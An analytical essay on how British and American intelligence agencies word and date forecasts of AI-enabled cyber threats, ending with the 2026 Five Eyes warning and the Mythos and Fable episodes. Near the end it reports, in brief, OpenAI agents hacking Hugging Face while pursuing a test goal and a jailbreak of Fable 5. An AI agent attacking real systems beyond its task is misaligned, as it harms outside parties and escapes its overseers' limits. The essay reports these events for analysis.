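# How intelligence agencies forecast frontier AI capability, and why their forecasts differ from the industry's

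## How intelligence agencies make and word a forecast

Intelligence and cyber security agencies publish forecasts of what artificial intelligence will soon make possible, chiefly for hackers. For years, these forecasts were more cautious than those of AI developers. But in June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that the most capable models would exceed the industry's own expectations within months.

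### The agencies

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. In every member except the United States, the national cyber security centre is part of the signals intelligence service, the agency that intercepts communications. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for instance, is part of GCHQ. In the United States, two bodies fill this role, the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency. Both signed the June statement.

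In Britain, the forecasts are made by NCSC Assessment, part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years, and in May 2025 it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its analysts write under rules shared with the rest of the British government. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005, is responsible for those rules. The post is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which counts more than 1,700 intelligence analysts in the profession.

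The nearest American equivalent is the National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the US intelligence community. *Who We Are*, published by the director's office (ODNI), describes the Council as a bridge between intelligence and policy that coordinates assessments across all the agencies. The most formal of these assessments are the National Intelligence Estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* cites someone who had worked on them and who called them considered judgements about the likely course of events, not predictions. Such judgements can still be checked afterwards in much the same way as predictions.

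Estimates deal with foreign developments, so they are an awkward fit for AI, where most of the leading developers are American. The public Annual Threat Assessment, which the Council helped prepare and the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) issued in March, has a different remit but also has little on future AI capability. It projects that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. By contrast, its section on AI states that the technology's impact on every industry will increase in the coming years and that China aims to take the lead by 2030, but gives no date or probability for anything a model will be able to do. The Council may well have gone further in classified work.

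About 20 of the Council's people had left or lost their posts by this summer, including the officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Two US officials said the CIA had stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, in a report that Drudge Retort carried as *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. Another official said the agency had recently resumed co-authoring some of them, and a CIA spokesperson said it "participates fully". By November a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the staff who had been let go to come back, according to an NBC News report relayed by Political Wire in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

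### From sources to key judgements

An intelligence assessment is a judgement that government analysts make about present or future events, using secret and open sources. NCSC Assessment names four kinds of material: classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. For a question about AI, an intercepted message might show what a foreign hacking group is trying to do with a model, and a security company can describe what it sees on its customers' networks. Academic papers supply measurements, and news reports supply most of the other information.

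Analysts normally start from a question that a minister or official has asked, though they sometimes write unprompted, particularly to give early warning. Under the common standards in PHIA (2025), they then have to consider how reliable and how old each source is, and whether somebody might have planted it. They should test rival explanations against one another, above all when forecasting trends, and say whether their view has changed since the last assessment. They also keep a fully referenced copy for audit, which notes the evidence for and against each judgement. The public versions of the two NCSC assessments contain the conclusions and a short argument but no such references, so outside readers have to take the secret part on trust.

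The main conclusions go at the top as key judgements, so that a busy reader can stop there. PHIA wants a judgement to contain a hypothesis, a word of probability and a timeframe, and to be falsifiable, meaning that events could prove it wrong. The NCSC met that standard in May 2025 when it wrote, in the body of its assessment, that skilled attackers would "highly likely" be using AI-enabled automation by 2027 to evade detection and work at larger scale. The document's first key judgement, that AI will almost certainly continue to make elements of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, is much safer, because it is hard to see how it could plausibly turn out false by 2027.

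Many judgements also rest on assumptions, which analysts use to frame an argument or fill a gap in the evidence. Both the British and the American rules encourage analysts to state any assumption that a judgement depends on. In January 2024, for example, the NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI that would transform society, such as a system that could learn to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It said the assumption needed to be kept under review because a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no security fix yet.

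A forecast can also contain an assumption. One of the NCSC's key judgements of May 2025 is that, if defences lag or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. If defenders improve quickly and critical systems hold up, the judgement has not failed, because its condition was not met. Such conditions are honest and often the only sensible way to word a forecast, but they make it harder to show that a forecaster was wrong.

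### Words for probability

British and American analysts mostly give probabilities in words. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), this is because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. But people interpret the same words differently. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an older article on the CIA's website, describes a questionnaire answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but did not agree at all on "possible".

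To make probability terms less ambiguous, agencies use a probability yardstick, an official table that ties each term to a range of percentages. The British yardstick comes from PHIA. The American one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), which lets analysts choose between two sets of terms.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | >0% to ≈5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
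| Highly unlikely | ≈10% to ≈20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | ≈25% to ≈35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | ≈40% to <50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | ≈55% to ≈75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | ≈80% to ≈90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | ≈95% to <100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

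The two tables look similar, but "unlikely" covers ten percentage points in the British one and twenty-five in the American one. An American analyst would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more like a warning.

In both countries, the official meaning of a probability word also differs from its everyday meaning. In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, that means a chance of between one in four and roughly one in three, though many readers will have taken it to mean that the development would not happen. A bank or a hospital would not want to ignore a risk that large. The same assessment includes the judgement "Technical surprise is likely." The NCSC applies the yardstick to every judgement it makes, so its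 analysts were giving a 55% to 75% chance that the technology would surprise them.

The British scale has six gaps of about five points each, such as those between 5% and 10% and between 20% and 25%, so nearly a third of the scale has no term. An analyst who thinks an event is exactly as likely as not has no British term for it and must lean one way or the other. The gaps probably do little harm in practice, since the limits are approximate and hardly anyone can tell a 35% chance from a 40% one. They may even help by keeping neighbouring terms distinct. The American ranges share endpoints, so an event with a probability of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

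Each probability word stands for a range rather than a single number. An evaluator therefore has to choose a number within that range before testing the forecasts for calibration (whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply) or calculating a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome).

### Confidence is something else

Analysts also rate their confidence, which is easily confused with probability. Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, while confidence, in PHIA's scheme, is how sound and stable the grounds for that probability are. An analyst asked for the chance of heads on a fair coin would say 50% with high confidence, because nothing she could read would change her estimate. Asked for the chance that one stranger will beat another at chess, she would also say 50%, but with low confidence, because watching one of them play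 for five minutes might raise her estimate to 80%.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. AI must count as a volatile subject, so a forecast about frontier models could rest on good sources and careful reasoning and still deserve a modest rating, because the subject will have changed within a few months. The published texts of the two NCSC assessments give no confidence ratings for their judgements, so the public can see how likely the analysts thought something was but not how easily they would have changed their minds.

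ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. If an analyst wrote "We have high confidence that an attack is likely," a hurried reader could think an attack is certain, when the analyst meant that good evidence supports a 55% to 80% chance of one.

### What exactly is being forecast

A forecast about AI can concern what a model will be able to do, who will use it, or what harm will follow. The NCSC's assessment of May 2025 contains all three kinds. Its judgement on fully automated attacks comes closest to a forecast of capability, though it still concerns attacks that someone has to build. The NCSC forecasts use when it says that criminals will highly likely make more use of AI by 2027, and harm when it expects more attacks against systems that nobody has updated.

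A model can be capable of causing harm without that harm occurring. It might be able to find serious flaws in software while its developer keeps it away from criminals, or criminals might get hold of it and find that the software's owners have already fixed the flaws. Assessing capability and assessing intent also require different evidence, since testing a model shows what it can do, while finding out what a hostile state intends to do with it is traditional intelligence work.

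The word "capability" can mislead here, because agencies may use it to describe attackers rather than AI models. In the central table of the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, the "capability" row describes attackers ranging from novices with little money to well-resourced states with experts in both AI and hacking. A separate row covers their intent. In what follows, a capability forecast means a prediction about the model.

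A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023 but no longer is, because newer models have surpassed it. A statement about "frontier models" in 2027 therefore concerns models that may not exist when the analyst writes it.

*Uplift* is the extra ability that an attacker gains from using AI. For example, phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, and clumsy spelling and grammar used to give many of them away. A swindler who writes poor English can now have a model write a clean message, and that improvement is uplift. In January 2024 the NCSC expected novices to gain "significant uplift" in this kind of deception over two years, though from a low base, and highly capable states to gain less. It expected novices to gain nothing in moving from one machine to another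 inside a network after a break-in. The ratings compare each attacker's ability with and without AI, so a novice with significant uplift may still be far less dangerous than a state team with hardly any. The ratings are ranked but have no quantities attached, and, somewhat oddly, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

A *time horizon* is a numerical measure of capability. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take only a few minutes, or may run all night. Neither NCSC assessment gives a forecast in these terms.

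## The view that AI speeds up threats that already exist

From late 2023 until the spring of 2026, the British and American governments told the public much the same thing, that AI would help hackers, fraudsters and hostile states do what they already did, only faster, on a larger scale and with less skill. They said it would add few new kinds of attack, and that the hardest attacks would still need experts. The danger could still be large, because a fraudster who sends ten thousand well-written messages instead of a hundred will probably find more victims, even though the method is not new.

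### The first dated judgements

The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The paper draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. It assesses that by 2025 generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content) would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones".

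The analysts wrote that attackers could already use models to tailor phishing messages to a victim and help replicate malware, which would make intrusions faster and more effective. Attackers' experiments with using models to find software flaws and evade detection were much less mature. The analysts judged generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Elsewhere they said their forecast covered the next 18 months, which would have ended in about April 2025.

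The analysts thought it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI at the same pace as everybody else, apart from a few early adopters. They expected it to help criminals with scams, impersonation, ransomware and voice cloning, but thought criminals were less likely to succeed in creating novel malware. Terrorists might use it for propaganda, recruitment and planning, but the analysts were almost certain that the need for materials and equipment would continue to limit their ability to carry out sophisticated physical attacks. They considered open-source models highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. This mattered because anyone can obtain open-source models, and some lack effective safeguards.

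The same analysts were almost certain that less skilled attackers would carry out attacks that had been beyond their ability, and that unanticipated threats would emerge. They also thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into the progress of the private companies whose products they were forecasting.

Researchers outside government reached a similar conclusion that year. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) found that the technology could significantly amplify digital, physical and political risks. They added that security officials should consider accidental harm as well as malicious use, a point that became more important later.

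### Uplift by attacker and by stage

In January 2024 the NCSC rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each of five stages of an attack over the next two years. The stages include reconnaissance (researching a target), social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), lateral movement (moving from one machine to others inside the network) and exfiltration (removing stolen data). The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

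| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering | Malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | None | Uplift |

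Most of the expected gains come at the beginning and end of an attack. A model can research a target, write a convincing email and pick out the valuable parts of stolen data. The middle stages, in which an attacker has to break software and find a way through an unfamiliar network, demand the most skill and show much less improvement. The NCSC expected malware development, the search for software flaws and lateral movement to "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term.

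The NCSC's ratings for malware and exploits seem to conflict with the accompanying text. The ratings give novices moderate uplift and organised criminals only minimal uplift, but in the text the NCSC considers it highly likely that any limited uplift in malware and exploit development will go to attackers who are already capable. The explanation is probably that novices would get better tools from others without learning to develop them. The NCSC notes beneath the ratings that organised criminals and others grouped with them will spread AI-enabled tools to novices, and in the text it considers it almost certain that capable groups will sell such tools to anyone willing to pay.

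The NCSC published the assessment on 24 January 2024. Its best-known judgement is that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". People who remember the assessment as cautious tend to remember this part, which covered only about the first eleven months of a two-year forecast. For the rest of the period, the NCSC expected better tools to spread through criminal and commercial markets, and saw a realistic possibility that skill, money and data would become less important as more sophisticated models proliferated.

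All of this also depended on the NCSC's assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. That assumption excludes only the most extreme case. It doesn't specify how much ordinary progress the analysts expected, and a model could become far better at hacking without coming close to such a breakthrough.

### A new date and a changed emphasis

When the NCSC returned to the subject in May 2025, it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". Such an attack would run from finding a way in to completing the operation without human guidance. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to keep experimenting with automating parts of the work, such as finding and exploiting flaws or rapidly changing malware to evade detection. It called this human-machine teaming and thought it would make attackers harder to track.

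The wording is close to that of the October 2023 forecast, but the date is two years later. Renewing a forecast is reasonable if the evidence still supports it. The change in what the forecast covers matters more. The UK government had written about fully automating "computer hacking", while the NCSC wrote about automating *advanced* attacks from end to end. If a model broke into a badly defended website entirely by itself, that would count against the first forecast but probably not the second.

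The sentence after this judgement, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," includes no word of probability. If full automation was only unlikely, then the need for skilled people was likely, not certain, and a reader who took the second sentence at face value would be more reassured than the first one justified.

Otherwise, the NCSC kept to the established view. It said AI was highly likely to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". In the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, data and expertise could use AI's full potential, while most other groups would rely on commercial and open-source models.

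The NCSC's headline view stayed the same between January 2024 and May 2025, but its view of where the danger lay changed considerably. In January 2024 it expected AI to offer limited help in finding software flaws. By May 2025 it thought AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development would highly likely be the most significant development. It expected that skilled attackers able to adapt or build their own models would get better at finding flaws for which no fix existed. For known flaws, the time between public disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

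Acceleration alone can be serious. Suppose a hospital takes ten days to install a security fix. If attackers need thirty days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the hospital has time to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, every such flaw leaves the hospital exposed for five days, even though the attackers use the same method. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, so it was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept up and a large number that did not.

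The warning "Technical surprise is likely" appears in the assessment's introductory context, below the key judgements, where a busy reader could easily miss it. It is a candid warning to publish next to a forecast, but it doesn't indicate which judgements a surprise would be most likely to upset, and a hospital or a bank cannot do much with it.

### What the American assessments contain

American intelligence officials have published much less about what attackers will be able to do with AI. ODNI's annual threat assessment, *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), discusses AI as part of what China and Russia are doing. It said China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". Russia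 was making deepfakes and had used AI-enabled anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. These uses apply AI to old activities such as propaganda and air defence. When Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate, she mentioned AI once, in a list of industries in which China aims to compete.

The March 2026 edition gives AI its own section, near the front. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and notes that armed forces have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It says AI might also help design weapons, affect cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The section gives no date or probability for any of these possibilities, and its only date is still 2030, China's target for leading in AI.

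The section on quantum computing, on the following page, is more specific. There the U.S. Intelligence Community describes a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption, states that no country has built one, and explains what would happen if someone did. It gives no date for that either, but readers know what to watch for. The AI section has no equivalent, such as a model that could carry out a whole intrusion without help.

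The assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community observes that ransomware groups, which extort money by locking up their victims' data, are shifting to faster attacks in higher volume, which is what one would expect if AI were amplifying an existing threat. One explanation for the omissions is that the assessment deals mainly with direct threats during the next year, though it looks as far as 2035 for missiles.

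Gabbard was more concrete at the Senate hearing on the new edition. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), she described a data-extortion operation from the previous August as a sign of things to come. She said the perpetrators had used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Extortion is not a new crime, so her example fits the amplification view well.

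Defense One noted that AI had a larger role in the 2026 edition than in 2024 or 2025, but that disinformation and election interference had nearly disappeared. In 2024 the intelligence agencies had warned that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and officials had discussed its use in elections at length. The omission is awkward even if one accepts the amplification view, because AI-generated propaganda is one of the clearest examples of it. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, criticised the assessment for hedging on current cyber operations and continuing to underestimate America's adversaries, but approved of its treatment of AI as a force multiplier for them. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, read the document as a shift towards treating technology as a contest between great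 powers. That seems right, and it may explain why the section covers who is ahead in much more detail than what the models will do.

### Why attackers might change slowly

The agencies had reasons to expect familiar threats rather than new ones. According to the UK government, criminals adopt technology much as other people do. A ransomware gang has staff, routines and income to protect, so it can be as slow as any other business to reorganise its work around a new tool. A few criminals will experiment early, and the rest will wait until they can buy a product that works.

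Advanced uses of AI also required resources that few attackers had. The NCSC reasoned in 2024 that training a model to write malware that current security filters would miss would require a large collection of good exploit data, and it saw only a realistic possibility that even highly capable states had enough. It would also require people who understood both AI and hacking, along with equipment, time and money. Most attackers who had all of these were already dangerous. The advantage from AI would go first to attackers who were already succeeding, and it would grow over time because each successful data theft could supply more training material.

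Perhaps the best argument for this view is that the old methods still work. Criminals still use phishing to gain initial access for ransomware attacks, and many organisations leave known flaws unfixed. North Korea places IT workers with false credentials in unsuspecting companies, and its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. A group that can make that much with stolen passwords and a fake CV has good reason to use AI to write a better CV, and little reason to gamble on a fully automated attack that nobody has tried.

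The NCSC expected AI to offset part of the threat by helping defenders detect attacks and design safer systems, although it said more work was needed to understand how large this effect would be. This was a reason to expect the overall threat to change gradually even if the models improved quickly.

### The view in September 2026

The American journalist Ken Klippenstein still held this view after a summer of alarming news about AI. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), he advised readers to "listen to the spy agencies", for whom, as he read them, AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He wrote that the agencies tend to exaggerate threats but had not joined in the talk of human extinction. If agencies that usually exaggerate threats don't exaggerate this one, that is some evidence that the danger is modest.

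Klippenstein found three short passages on the dangers of AI in the 2026 threat assessment, none of which mentioned extinction or superintelligence. The Department of Homeland Security listed five problems, and he matched nearly all of them to something older. To him, AI disinformation was more propaganda, online radicalisation was familiar from a decade of social media, and officials had worried about chemical and biological weapons since at least the Clinton years. He also cited RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Its researchers described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to problems that people already face. They examined three routes to extinction, through engineered pathogens, geo-engineering and nuclear war, and Klippenstein emphasised the physical and operational constraints on AI bringing about any of them.

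Klippenstein's argument is a fair objection to treating extinction as the intelligence agencies' view, but it is weaker evidence about what models will soon be able to do. The homeland security assessment he linked to dates from September 2024, two years and several generations of models ago. The threat assessment is an official list of threats mainly for the coming year, so leaving out superintelligence does not mean the agencies found it unlikely. One of his three passages also weakens his argument. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that it was essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines", and losing control of machines is not a threat that existed before in anything like the same form.

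On the same day, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI war machines, while technology executives get very rich. Like Klippenstein, she prefers to focus on present problems over imagined ones, but hers are harms from the AI industry itself, which could be just as serious whether or not models improved quickly.

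### The reply that the view assumes slow progress

The main objection to this view is that it assumes models will improve slowly, which is a little unfair to what the agencies wrote. In October 2023 the UK government stated that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations" and was unlikely to slow before 2025. Its analysts were almost certain that developers would release larger and better language models, but unsure how far this would lead to significantly better practical applications. The cautious assumption was therefore about how much better models would improve attacks.

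The step looked long in 2023 because an attacker needed expertise to get anything advanced out of a model. If the model supplies that expertise, a novice no longer has to recruit someone who understands both AI and hacking. If a commercial model can already find flaws without further training, the novice does not need a private collection of exploit data either. Adoption could also become much quicker, since it would require only a subscription or a download. Most of the arguments for gradual change therefore share the assumption that the model will remain a tool for people who already know what they are doing.

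The NCSC partly anticipated this. It wrote in January 2024 that publicly available models had already largely removed the need for attackers to create their own for simple operations such as targeted phishing. Anyone who expected models to improve rapidly would have asked when this would also be true of harder operations. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that scarcity would matter less "over time", but gave no date.

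Proponents of the amplification view can reply that a capable model does not necessarily lead to an attack, because developers can restrict who uses it, criminals may be slow to change their habits, and phishing will remain cheap. These are reasonable points about use and harm, but they give little support to a forecast that the models themselves will be unable to run an advanced attack by a given date.

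Attacks that no criminal or state intended pose a different difficulty. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the website Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the risk of extinction as impossible to quantify and present predictions of it as guesswork, but concludes from this episode that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise. The NCSC's 2024 table also describes each attacker's intent, as high for states and organised criminals and opportunistic for novices, but it has no entry for an AI agent that attacks a real website during a test.

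One could still classify the episode as an existing threat, since people were breaking into websites long before there were AI agents. But by that standard it is hard to think of anything that would count as new, because even a flaw discovered by a model or a fully automated intrusion would fit an existing category. If "existing" is this broad, almost no event could disprove the claim that AI amplifies existing threats, whereas some events would contradict the forecast "unlikely to 2027".

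## The view that models will exceed industry expectations within months

On 22 June 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne signed a statement with a much shorter horizon than the agency's judgement thirteen months earlier that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027". The other five signatories were Stephanie Crowe of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Rajiv Gupta of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, David Imbordino of the NSA, and Nick Andersen, acting director of the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

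The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that frontier models were "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. They added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC had described keeping pace with frontier AI as a matter for "the decade to come".

### Three pages, mostly of advice

In most of the statement, the agencies tell company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, deal with old systems that suppliers no longer support, limit who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies concede that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They also want defenders to use AI, for instance to find flaws earlier, and want boards to make sure that protections will work in a real incident.

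The central claim is vague for a forecast. PHIA asks for a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe, but the agencies gave little more than a loose timeframe. They named no task that models could not do in June but would be able to do by the winter. They cited no test result and no source for what "industry" expects. "Anticipated" is not a term on the British or the American yardstick, and it does not specify who anticipates the change. The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity* says the models will "likely" exceed expectations, but the agencies gave no probability and the reporter supplied that word.

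It is unclear whether the months refer to the time until models exceed expectations or the time until attack and defence look fundamentally different, which would surely take longer. Near the end of the statement, the agencies use the same contrast for a milder claim, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Hardly anyone would have disputed that by June 2026. If the famous sentence means only this, the agencies were forecasting much less than most people thought.

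### What the headlines added

The agencies did not write that models able to bring down governments were months away, but many people read that they had. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported in *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* that the agencies had warned of models "capable of taking down governments and businesses". Basford Canales's Guardian article has a milder headline, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, but the web address of a syndicated copy still contains "take down governments", so an editor probably toned the headline down after publication.

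Other outlets described the threat in their own words. CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan) referred to attacks that could "overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses". Euronews' *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (Davies, 2026) described the models "wreaking havoc" on governments and businesses, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described them as capable of "crippling" both. The agencies' text uses the word "government" only in the names of two of the signatories' organisations.

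Other reports changed what the agencies had said was months away. In *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that such models were months "from public release", and a former intelligence officer wrote in The Cipher Brief that they were months from "broad availability". The agencies mentioned neither release nor availability, and forecasting a release partly means predicting a company's decision.

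The summary of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) came closer, describing a greater risk to cyber security than expected. But the headline is odd because the agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI.

The alarm in the news reports came from the agencies, which warned that "breaches will occur" and could grow into major operational and financial crises. But the agencies said that something would happen within months without saying what, so reporters had to supply the events themselves, and they chose dramatic ones.

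### Whose expectations?

"Industry expectations" could mean any of three very different forecasts: what AI developers expect of their own models, what the security industry expects of attackers, or what ordinary companies plan for.

Grammatically, "industry" most likely means the AI developers, since the sentence is about frontier models and they make them. This is also the most startling interpretation, because it means the agencies are claiming that the next models will surprise the people training them. To know that, the agencies would need evidence that the developers lacked, perhaps about foreign competitors. The officials who spoke to Axios did mention foreign competitors, but they said that cheaper Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American ones faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated, so they were describing the agencies' expectations as too low, rather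 than the industry's.

The audience also counts against this interpretation. The agencies were writing to boards and executives, and the chairman of a supermarket chain, for example, would have little use for knowing that Anthropic had underestimated its next model. The agencies use the word "industry" only one other time, when they call on "leaders across industry – including vendors" to act. There it plainly means business in general, including technology suppliers.

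If the agencies meant the security industry, that fits the rest of the sentence, which is about cyber capabilities. Security firms have to form expectations about attackers to do their work, such as how soon attacks will follow the disclosure of a flaw. New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, offers some support for this reading, since in it the agency promises to work with "industry, including vendors who have been testing these models". But the statement addresses boards rather than security professionals. The agencies insist that cyber resilience "is not an IT issue" and ask boards to give their security staff more authority and money, which suggests that they thought the security staff already understood.

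Reading "industry expectations" as what companies plan for fits the audience best. It also fits the advice, which asks leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs" and warns them about outdated assumptions. Few boards have an explicit view of frontier AI, but their plans imply one. A water company that intends to replace an old control system in 2029 is in effect assuming that nobody will break into it before then. The writer in The Cipher Brief took the warning in much this way, saying that a defensive posture meant to last three years could be out of date before its first review.

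The agencies probably meant businesses and the people who secure them, without clearly distinguishing the two. That reading makes the claim easier to believe but less remarkable. Almost any public forecast by AI developers would surprise a company with a three-year security plan, so the agencies could be right about that company without predicting faster progress than the developers do. It also makes the claim very hard to check, because the agencies cited no survey of what boards expected in June 2026. A claim about developers' expectations would be easier to test, since developers publish predictions.

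### What had happened by June

The warning is better supported than its wording suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to vetted organisations because of the risk it posed to other people's software. According to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, by New Zealand's NCSC, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said the model could also turn previously unknown flaws into working exploits. In January 2024 the British NCSC had expected this kind of work to keep relying on human expertise in the near term.

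Two British ministers wrote to business leaders the following week, on 15 April. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They wrote that AISI now estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, capabilities would grow to eight times their level in a year, rather than a little under three times. The ministers told companies to plan for a rapid increase over the next year.

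Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that AI cyber capabilities were accelerating "even faster than had been previously envisaged". The June statement is rather like this letter without the numbers. But they did not explain whose earlier expectations they meant, or what exactly was doubling. A week later Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same AISI evaluation and called Mythos only "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Ofcom still thought the model marked a clear escalation, but a company that received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how large the advance was.

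The ministers pointed out that OpenAI had just expanded its programme for giving security professionals access to its models, and they expected more companies to follow. If only one company could build such a model, its caution might keep the capability from attackers for years, but with several companies close behind and foreign ones catching up, the delay is more likely to be months. Basford Canales quoted Olivia Shen, an expert on AI and national security at the University of Sydney, who expected the next Mythos to be "just around the corner" and noted that outsiders see only the models that developers have released.

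On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were still off when the Five Eyes agencies published their warning ten days later.

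The order shows how worried American officials were, but it is weaker evidence of what the models could do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the matter down, but the government published no contrary evidence in its order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to the models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

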